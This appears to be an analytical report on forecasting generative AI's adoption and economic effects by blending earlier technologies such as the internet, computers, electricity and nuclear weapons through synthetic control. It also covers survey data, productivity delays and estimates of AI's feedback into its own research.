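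The formula isn't much use for AI yet. Four yearly figures give only three changes, so $m-3$ is zero and the expected squared error is infinite. With such a short record, a forecaster has good reason to look to other technologies but can't test whether they improve the forecast.

### Moving the date back

Users of synthetic control run a kind of hindcast called *backdating*. The analyst pretends that the event happened earlier, chooses the weights from data before the false date, and checks whether the mix still tracks the target until the real event. Abadie describes this test for German reunification, with the date moved from 1990 to 1980. The mix followed West German income closely through the 1980s, and a gap opened only around 1990. The estimated income loss also remained when he dropped each of the five weighted countries in turn.

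Backdating shows whether the weights remain valid for another ten years. It is easier than forecasting, because the analyst already knows what the other countries earned in the 1980s.

A forecaster could choose weights using AI's first three years and predict the fourth, but that gives only one result. She can learn more by testing the method on an older technology, using only data from before a chosen date to predict what happened afterward.

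### A fair test: the internet from 1995

Suppose she wants to know how well a composite analogue would have predicted the internet. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, so in 1995 it was about as old as AI is now, counting from ChatGPT. A fair test could go like this:

1. Write down the outcome, the starting dates and the scoring rule. The outcome could be the share of American adults online in 2005, and the score could be the miss in percentage points.
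2. Choose donors that started by 1981, so that their fourteenth year was over by 1995. This excludes mobile phones and CD players. Take the donors from lists of promising technologies published before 1995, so that the pool includes disappointments such as videotex, an early service that sent pages of text to home screens.
3. Score the attributes only from documents and figures published by 1995. Remove the technologies' names where possible, and have two people score them independently.
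4. Choose the weights by a written rule and publish them before anyone on the team looks at the donors' fourteenth-year figures.
5. Make rival forecasts from the plain average of the donors, the single nearest donor and a trend line through the internet's own record.
6. Compare all the forecasts with the outcome, then repeat the test on other technologies.

Abadie points out that the plain average and the nearest donor are both special cases of donor weights, so the same program can produce both. The trend line should use log-odds to keep it below 100%.

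The written rule in step 4 matters because people can easily adjust weights to suit a story. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) likewise recommends using formal models rather than unstructured judgement as the core of new-product forecasts.

Some hindsight would remain, because anyone designing the test today knows that the internet succeeded and has read many explanations of why. They might include attributes that a forecaster in 1995 might have overlooked, such as how much each new user adds to a technology's value for everyone else. One safeguard is to use a list of attributes written before 1995. In 1983 Everett Rogers listed five that affect adoption: a technology's advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with existing habits, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how visible its benefits are.

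Using AI models as raters would make the problem worse. Vartanova and colleagues' check wouldn't work for the internet, because both the older and the newer version of the model would have been trained on text that describes how the internet turned out.

Choosing the internet as the target also relies on hindsight, because it is famous for having succeeded. The forecaster should test every technology on the 1995 lists that has usable records, including the ones that failed. She should also report every version of the method she tries, since the best of ten will look good partly by luck.

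### How many targets would it take?

The internet is only one test case, so it can't show which forecasting method is best. If the composite and the three other methods were equally good, the composite would still come first one time in four by chance.

Suppose one method's error is smaller than another's by $d$ on average, and this advantage has a standard deviation of $s$ across targets. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% test, the number of independent targets needed is roughly

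$$n\approx 7.85\,\Big(\frac{s}{d}\Big)^2 .$$

The electronics study published its errors for each product, which give a rough idea of $s$ and $d$. The figures here count each product equally.

| Comparison | Average advantage (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Targets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar over the single most similar | 11.6 | 25.5 | 38 |
| Five most similar over all 23, without personal video recorders | 4.3 | 10.7 | 48 |
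| Five most similar over all 23, with personal video recorders | 0.03 | 22.3 | Millions |

A single product eliminates the advantage of similar analogues over a plain average. If the true advantage were 5 points, a test would need 36 targets to detect it with the smaller standard deviation and 157 with the larger one.

The CHAT dataset has only about forty distinct technologies outside medicine. The oldest can't serve as targets because they have no older donors, and technologies from the same decade aren't fully independent. With ten targets and the larger standard deviation, the test would be likely to detect a composite's advantage over the plain average only if it were about 20 points or more.

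Hindsight can't influence a forecast made before the outcome is known. Vartanova and colleagues have made such forecasts for eleven products launched in 2025 or 2026, predicting how many people will own each one in 2027.

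## How closely does early AI adoption follow earlier technologies?

Surveys already show how AI use has grown since 2024, whereas a product that has just gone on sale has no such record to forecast from. Three economists designed one of these surveys to be comparable with old government surveys of computer and internet use, which makes it the best source for matching AI to earlier technologies.

### The same question, forty years apart

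For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) modelled their questions on the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. In 1984 that survey added a question for workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Bick, Blandin and Deming ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then whether people use it outside work. (Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.) Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user, even if they rarely use it.

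The surveys differ more in their samples than in their questions. Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 at a time, using an online panel that isn't a random sample, and weight the answers to represent the population. The government survey covers about 50,000 households, and its basic computer questions changed little between 1984 and 1997, according to Kominski and Newburger's *Access Denied* (1999). Any bias toward AI users in the online panel is probably small. In a survey that recruited by postal address and included people without internet access, 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT in February 2024, compared with 29% in the online panel later that year.

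The order of the questions made a bigger difference. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reported that 39.4% of adults used generative AI in August 2024. According to a note on the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the researchers later changed the order and revised their 2024 results. The figure for that quarter is now 44.6%.

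The table counts years from each technology's first mass-market product. Bick and colleagues date computers from the IBM PC of 1981, the internet from 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The AI figures come from their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The internet figures come from FRED's *Internet users for the United States* and cover all ages. The computer figures come from Newburger's *Computer Use in the United States* (1999) and cover all adults.

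| Years since launch | Generative AI | Internet | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 21.6% | no survey |
| 3 | 55.9% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| 3.5 | 61.8% | 33.0%* | 19.3%* |
| 5 | – | 43.1% | 22.2%* |
| 8 | – | 61.7% | 28.1% |

(Starred figures are straight-line estimates between surveys.)

By mid-2026, AI adoption had reached the internet's eighth-year level. Computers took 16 years to reach 47% adoption, about the same level as AI after two years.

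The size of AI's lead over the internet depends on whose internet figures we use. According to Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007), 36% of American adults went online in 1997 and 41% in 1998. Newburger's government survey found 22% in October 1997. With Pew's figures, AI's lead shrinks from 25 points to 10 at two years and from 26 points to 15 at three. The two surveys' 1997 figures differ by more than most of the effects a forecaster would try to measure.

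### Workers and firms

In their first paper, Bick and colleagues concluded that AI was spreading at work only about as fast as computers had. After two years, 27% of workers used AI on the job, compared with 25% who used computers after three. Outside work, AI was far ahead (34% against 5%), probably because people could try it free on devices they already owned, while computers were expensive.

The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* changes that conclusion, finding that AI has spread faster at work too. The researchers' series for workers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, rose from 31.0% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Computers reached 45.8% of workers in 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC was released.

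Other surveys give broadly similar figures. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for work, though this question is narrower than one about all generative AI. In South Korea, the share using generative AI for work was 51.8%, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026).

Early users of AI also resembled early users of computers. About 40% of American workers with degrees used AI for work in 2024, twice the share of those without, and the pattern for computers in 1984 was nearly the same. The main exception is that men were more likely to use AI, while women were more likely to use computers because many worked as secretaries.

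The share of firms using AI is much lower. When the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, its estimate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. With a broader question, the estimate was about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The new wording added more to the estimate than the previous two years of growth had, so a forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for a surge in adoption.

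But growth was fast on the old question too. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. He compares the 18% of firms with the 41% of workers who used generative AI that November. According to TechInformed, a third survey, of executives, implies that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI. These figures can all be right, because the Census estimate counts a firm with three employees as much as one with a million, and many workers use AI before their employers officially adopt it. The worker and household figures are more useful for matching because the early computer surveys asked people, not firms.

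### Fitting the weights

With generative AI as the target and the other two technologies as donors, we can now try synthetic control on real data. Let $w$ be the internet's weight and $1-w$ the computer's. Three years after launch, the mix is at $18.3+11.8w$ percent, and AI is at 55.9%. Half a year later the mix is at $19.3+13.7w$ percent and AI is at 61.8%. (The fit leaves out year two because there was no computer survey that early.) The best weight minimizes

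$$(37.6-11.8w)^2+(42.5-13.7w)^2 .$$

Since $w$ can't exceed one, both brackets are positive, and both shrink as $w$ rises. The best fit is therefore $w=1$, which gives the internet all the weight and computers none. Even then, the mix falls short of AI adoption by 26 points at three years and 29 points at three and a half. AI lies well outside the donors' convex hull, and the method in effect reduces to nearest-neighbour matching.

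The resulting forecast is useless because it predicts that 43% of adults will use AI in late 2027, although 62% already do. Allowing negative weights produces a mix of 314% internet and −214% computers, which fits both dates to within about one percentage point but predicts 88% adoption in late 2027 and 134% in late 2030.

The internet's curve may still be useful for forecasting if AI is simply ahead of it. A forecaster could add AI's average lead at two, three and three and a half years, 26.5 percentage points, to the internet's curve. She could instead compare odds, meaning the number of users per non-user. AI's odds were 3.1, 2.9 and 3.3 times the internet's at those ages, a fairly steady ratio. A third option is to assume that AI moves along the internet's curve 2.3 times as fast, since AI took 3.5 years to reach the adoption level the internet reached after eight.

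| How the forecast uses the internet's curve | Late 2027 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with all the weight | 43% | 62% |
| Plus 26.5 points | 70% | 88% |
| With 3.1 times the odds | 70% | 83% |
| At 2.3 times the speed | 72% | 72% |

The three adjusted forecasts nearly agree for 2027 but differ by up to 16 percentage points for 2030. A constant lead in percentage points would put AI adoption above 100% by 2034. The faster curve levels off because American internet use stayed between about 69% and 75% from 2006 to 2015, and AI would reach that plateau before 2028. We can't tell which adjustment is right from only three observations of AI adoption, all within eighteen months.

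### Moving the starting date

AI stays outside the hull even if we count from GPT-3 in 2020 instead of ChatGPT. The earlier start makes AI look slower, because the same figures then belong to ages 4, 5 and 5.5. At those ages, the internet was at 35.8%, 43.1% and about 46.1%. AI is still 10 to 16 points higher at each age, so the internet again gets all the weight.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Starting the AI timeline in that year changes the best match from a single technology to a mix of 81% internet and 19% computers.

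| Date of AI figure | Age of AI from 2017 | AI | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 7 | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Late 2025 | 8 | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 8.5 | 61.8% | 56.6% |

The average levels are close, so a forecaster who checked only the average miss could mistake the mix for a good match. But AI rose by 15 points while the mix rose by only four. Using the earlier date puts AI inside the hull because it compares AI's period of rapid growth with a period when internet adoption was slowing.

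The start dates chosen for the donor technologies are also debatable. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. If we dated the internet from 1991, when the World Wide Web opened to the public, its adoption level after three years would be 4.9% instead of 30.1%. Counting from the first mass-market product is reasonable, but it ignores the internet's early years at universities and AI before ChatGPT.

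### Why earlier gains came late

Rapid adoption doesn't guarantee rapid productivity gains. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly electric motors changed American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged during the following decade.

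The biggest gains from electric motors required a new factory layout, and owners had little reason to pay for one while the old steam-powered plant still worked. The delay in adoption therefore depended partly on how long buildings and machinery lasted, and a better motor wouldn't have removed it.

Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. Growth sped up about 14 years after IBM released its PC.

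Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their theory of such delays the productivity J-curve. Firms have to spend money and time on training and new procedures before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. Official statistics include the cost of this work but mostly don't count its results as investment, so measured productivity can fall at first.

Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. Their firm moves five of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls 5%, although the firm is building something valuable. When the five return to their old jobs, the new procedures let all 100 produce $11 million. Measured productivity then rises about 16%, but it is only 10% above its original level. The statistics understate progress during the redesign and overstate it afterwards.

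### What AI has changed so far

Bick and colleagues asked workers how much longer their previous week's work would have taken without AI. In late 2024, those who used AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours. About a quarter of workers used AI, so the savings came to 1.4% of all working hours. In a standard model of the economy, that implies a potential productivity gain of 1.1%, somewhat higher than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7%.

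The time workers save with generative AI has grown slowly, from 1.6% of work hours in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* That adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if workers use all the saved time to produce more, and less if they take longer breaks. Ordinary variation in productivity statistics could easily hide an effect of that size. The savings are also based on workers' own guesses about how much longer their work would have taken without AI.

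AI use is also shallow. People use AI in 6.3% of working hours, up from 4.1%, according to the FRED Blog. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. Heavy use is concentrated in a few companies. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the tenth of its business customers that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much text per user with its models as typical firms, though the volume of text doesn't measure useful work.

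Software is a good place to look for early effects because programmers took up AI quickly. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases). Some of the extra code may be for products that aren't finished yet. Testing, review and deciding what to build may also have become the main limits on releases.

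There is a similar gap between companies' use of AI and its effect on their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This shows that new users aren't quickly seeing measurable gains. Profits may still have risen, since firms already in the 37% could have gained more in the second year.

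By contrast, SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis in which each additional percentage point of time saved with AI was associated with industry productivity growth 2.7 points further above its earlier trend. But the correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for about a tenth of the variation between industries. Saving 1% of hours should raise output per hour by about 1%, so an association nearly three times as large suggests that the industries also differed in other ways. Those that were already improving fast may have been quicker to adopt AI.

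### The usual delay, or a shorter one?

Anthropic (2025) argues that AI is spreading unusually fast because it is useful for many tasks, runs on existing digital infrastructure and needs no specialized training. Anthropic sells AI models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the adoption surveys support it. These advantages could also shorten the delay before productivity growth speeds up. Workplace adoption of AI went as far in 3.5 years as the computer's did in its first 12. If the computer's 14-year productivity delay shrank in the same proportion, AI's would last about four years and end around the end of 2026. If so, national productivity growth should be clearly above its earlier trend by 2028, and the share of firms reporting higher profits should soon start to rise.

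On the other reading, people can get AI without the delay of earlier technologies, by opening a chatbot, but organizations still need time to reorganize around it. A hospital or a bank may need years to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Use would then keep growing for several years, perhaps passing 70% of adults in 2027 or 2028, with only small gains in national productivity before the 2030s. If AI followed electricity's delay of about forty years, the largest gains would come in the 2060s.

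We can't choose between these readings based on the history of electric motors and computers, because the comparison depends on how we measure AI use. Productivity growth sped up when motors supplied about half of factory power, and again when about half of workers used computers. AI has nearly reached the computer threshold, with 45% of workers using it. But the share of factory power is more comparable to the share of working hours that involve AI, which is 6.3%, only slightly above the motors' share in 1899. If the share of working hours keeps growing at its recent rate of about 28% a year, it will reach half in late 2034.

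The results for software and profits so far fit the longer delay better, but they would also fit a fast J-curve near its low point, or AI never producing a large gain. A forecaster can distinguish the first two possibilities by 2028, when the shorter delay should have ended. Ruling out the third could take much longer, because the usual delay could also explain weak results well into the 2030s.

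## Can AI be forecast as a blend of electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet?

Adoption surveys can compare AI with computers and the internet because individuals decide whether to use each one. The surveys can't include nuclear weapons, which individuals don't adopt. People who liken AI to electricity are usually thinking of its effects on the economy and the balance of power, which adoption surveys don't measure. Each comparison has serious defenders, who emphasize different traits of AI.

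### The case for electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) criticize scholars of war for treating AI as a narrow invention, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. They think AI is a general-purpose technology, which by their definition must have many kinds of use as well as many users. A screw doesn't qualify because, although every industry uses screws, they only fasten things.

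One study of electricity's effect on armies and navies found that it changed them slowly and in many places at once. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Countries also needed a strong civilian electrical industry to benefit militarily from electricity. Russia's was weak, and in 1914 its army suffered a huge defeat at Tannenberg after the Germans intercepted its marching orders. Yet Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign ones. Submarines needed only a small group of specialists, while electrification needed skilled people everywhere. If Russia's problem had been general poverty or conservative officers, its submarines should have lagged just as badly, a comparison that few arguments from analogy include.

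Ding and Dafoe expect that AI's largest military effects could take until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They admit that they can't generalize much from one historical case, and that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously.

### The case for nuclear weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that comparing AI with electricity, software and the printing press leaves out the danger to national security. They prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are useful in peacetime but can also kill huge numbers of people. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

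If one country tries to build superintelligent AI first, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project by hacking or even bombing its data centres. The country could endanger every other country if it loses control of the system, and could dominate them if it keeps control. The threat of sabotage may deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to track advanced chips as they track uranium, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

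*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, but they also list many differences. Private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risks. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble finding them. Controls on chips also become less effective once somebody releases a trained model for others to copy.

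Hatz's main finding is that much of this work doesn't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Anyone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that failure even if AI is nothing like a bomb. But a composite forecast that gives nuclear weapons a fifth of the weight does depend on the resemblance, because it uses their outcome to predict AI's.

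### The case for the internet and ordinary technology

Like the internet, AI has spread quickly through private firms. A synthetic control fitted to adoption figures, with only the internet and the computer as donors, put all the weight on the internet.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI's effects to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly, however fast the models improve. On this view, a forecaster could reasonably mix electricity with the internet and leave out nuclear weapons.

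### A composite with invented scores

All three comparisons could be partly right, since AI could be as broad in its uses as electricity, as dangerous as nuclear weapons and as quick to spread as the internet. A composite analogue is meant to combine these attributes. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are invented. The last column shows the distance from AI, with the three attributes weighted equally.

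| | Breadth of use | Capacity for mass harm | Speed of spread | Distance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Internet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| AI | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | – |
| Best composite | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The best weights are 0.79 on the internet, 0.21 on nuclear weapons and zero on electricity. Electricity drops out because the internet is almost as broad and much closer to AI on speed. With $w$ as the internet's weight and the rest on nuclear weapons, the squared distance is

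$$(0.9-0.9w)^2+(0.8w-0.3)^2+(0.6-0.5w)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $w=1.35/1.70\approx0.79$.

The composite falls short of AI on every attribute and is only 15% closer to AI than the internet is by itself. Adding nuclear weapons raises the harm score from 0.2 to 0.36 but lowers breadth from 0.9 to 0.71 and speed from 0.8 to 0.70. AI scores high on all three attributes and none of the donors does, so changing the weights to raise the composite's score on one attribute lowers its score on another.

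If the weights didn't have to sum to one, a forecaster could match AI exactly with 0.91 of the internet, 0.51 of nuclear weapons and 0.08 of electricity, a total of 1.50. This sum may be closer to what people mean when they say that AI is like both the internet and nuclear weapons. Adding could make sense for effects, as it did when Wang and Eck added an oil-supply shock to a financial one, but not for timing, because nobody expects AI to take as long to spread as most of the internet's spread plus half of that of nuclear weapons.

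### How easily the weights change

If the forecaster drops speed and matches only breadth and harm, the weights are 0.72 on the internet and 0.28 on nuclear weapons, not very different from before. But if a colleague then scores the internet's capacity for harm at 0.15 instead of 0.20, the weights become 0.65 on electricity, 0.35 on nuclear weapons and zero on the internet.

This happens because a mix of 90% electricity and 10% nuclear weapons has a breadth of 0.9 and a harm score of 0.19, almost exactly the internet's scores. With a harm score of 0.20, the internet is slightly closer to AI than that mix is, and with 0.15 it is slightly farther away. The two composites have nearly the same attributes, with a breadth of about 0.65 and a harm score of about 0.42.

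The forecasts can still be far apart. Suppose the internet took 15 years to spread, electricity 45 and nuclear weapons 50 (these figures are also invented). The first composite then predicts 25 years and the second 47. Nobody can score the internet's capacity for harm to the nearest 0.05, so a forecaster who used only these two attributes couldn't defend either prediction.

Two blends with nearly the same attributes but very different outcomes also fail the additivity check, which suggests that an important attribute is missing. Here it is speed, the only attribute on which the internet and electricity are far apart. If she puts speed back, the same change of 0.05 moves the weights only from 0.79 and 0.21 to 0.77 and 0.23.

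The composite may also underestimate AI's harm. If a technology's harm equals its breadth times its destructive capacity, as in the earlier example, AI's harm is 0.63. The composite predicts only 0.14, because the only very destructive donor has a breadth of zero.

### What composites have in their favour

A composite makes its assumptions visible. Someone who calls AI the new electricity also assigns weights, 100% to electricity and 0% to everything else, without listing the attributes that justify them. Once the scores are in a table, a critic can change one and see how much the forecast moves, as the colleague did with the internet's harm score.

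A weighted mix also keeps one vivid example from determining the whole forecast. If a forecaster publishes her weights in advance, she can't later shift them unnoticed toward whichever technology AI turned out to resemble.

Researchers already combine precedents without giving them numerical weights. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of nuclear arms races, in which each side fears falling behind, with features of patent races, in which the winner gains most and nobody knows how close the finish is. In the model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because developers then deploy less mature systems sooner. A weighted average of the outcomes of past arms races and patent races could not have produced that result, because it comes from the two kinds of race operating at once. A forecaster who understands how each precedent worked may do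 better to combine the mechanisms than to average the outcomes.

### Whether AI has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of past cases to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They place events on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble them. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for setting premiums. A country's exit from the euro is harder to forecast, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. They argue that extinction from AI resembles past cases far less than any of these events do, and that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or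 the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They contrast this with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody knows of a comparable relationship for AI that runs from small accidents to extinction.

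The objection also holds for composite forecasts of extinction. Freitas-Groff's estimate from past inventions showed that any figure above zero has to come from a prior, and adding more technologies to the mix doesn't change that.

Relying on forecasters' judgment instead of past cases isn't reassuring, however. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The experts' 75th percentile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th percentile estimate.

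The objection is weaker for outcomes that past technologies also had. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, and they direct their argument at estimates of existential risk. Many technologies have spread through firms, so a forecaster can at least measure how far off a composite would have been in predicting the spread of earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask that governments be able to explain to the public any probability they act on. Published weights help with that, but only if the scores behind them come from evidence, because invented scores like the ones above make a guess look more precise than it is.

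### Choosing the traits that give the answer you want

An advocate can choose attributes to favour a comparison as easily as they can choose the comparison itself. Ding and Dafoe look at how general a technology is, which makes electricity a good match for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues stress military use and catastrophic harm, so nuclear weapons fit well. Both may have good reasons for their choices, but a composite based on only one side's attributes would repeat that side's conclusion.

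Using both lists doesn't settle the argument, because the two sides would also score AI differently. In the table, the three attributes stay the same and only AI's score for capacity for mass harm changes.

| AI's score for mass harm | Weight on the internet | Weight on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 35% |

A forecaster who thinks AI is ordinary technology would choose a score near the top of the table, where nuclear weapons get little weight, while one who shares Hendrycks's fears would choose a score near the bottom. The method can't settle which of them is right, because AI's capacity for harm is one of its inputs. Using it to forecast harm is also circular, since the forecaster has to judge how dangerous AI is before she can choose the precedents for estimating that danger.

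Defenders can reply that a single comparison has the same problem, only less visibly. With a composite, people who disagree can each fill in the scores and compare forecasts. For example, using the invented times of 15 and 50 years, a harm score of 0.3 gives a forecast of about 16 years for AI to spread, and a score of 1.0 gives about 27 years. The two camps would then know how much of their disagreement about timing comes from the harm score. They could also agree on the attributes before either side sees the weights, and let people with no stake in the result do the scoring.

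### A trait that no donor has

AI systems now help build better AI systems. The think tank CFG gives this as one reason historical analogies are of limited use for advanced AI, along with the unprecedented pace of progress and uncertain geopolitics.

A composite can't take account of a trait that none of its donors has. Suppose the forecaster adds a fourth attribute, the technology's part in its own development, and scores AI at 0.8 and all three donors at zero. Every mix of the donors then scores zero too, so the best weights stay at 0.79 and 0.21 and the forecast doesn't change. The problem shows up only in the distance between AI and the composite, which rises from 0.43 to 0.91.

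CFG wrote scenarios instead. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. This approach can describe a future without precedent, but it doesn't attach probabilities, and it depends on the team's judgement of what is plausible, as a blend depends on the choice of donors.

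In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its research and engineering work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the work reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

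The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and no donor in the pool has risen nearly as fast. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how the work is divided, not how fast it goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time, and the other 74% went no faster than before, the work as a whole would speed up by only about 35%. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, so the true figure could be higher, but the index doesn't show how much higher. The same caution applies to Anthropic's report, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

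### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. An elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration when

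$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1 .$$

The first term, which every technology has, is how past progress affects further progress. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because new ideas become harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more research. The second term is a loop particular to AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and it then finds even better ones.

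Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, and they see ample evidence that this figure has been rising.

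This gives some support to the use of composites. Feedback isn't unique to AI, since engineers use computers to design better computers, and the older technologies' records already include the effects of any feedback they had. AI's feedback loop also appears too weak so far to sustain an acceleration, and it could weaken further if research runs short of data, computing power or human judgement.

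A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal. The estimated 9% is 60% of the required 15%. By the paper's equations, if the loop stayed at that strength and researchers and computing power grew steadily, algorithms would eventually improve at least 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5). A composite of technologies with much weaker loops would miss most of that speedup.

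The 15% threshold is also only two thirds higher than the 9% estimate, which is a small gap compared with the uncertainty. Most of the evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes from their own reports. They reported 1.4 to 2 times their normal productivity in one survey and about 4 times in an Anthropic document. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

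Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily change the rest of the economy at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that most jobs require, and the narrow abilities could improve much faster. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

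A forecaster could therefore publish the composite's weights now and state that she will withdraw the forecast if estimates of the feedback reach 15% per point. She would also need a separate scenario for that case, with its own probability, and she couldn't derive either from the older technologies.

### Questions that suit a composite

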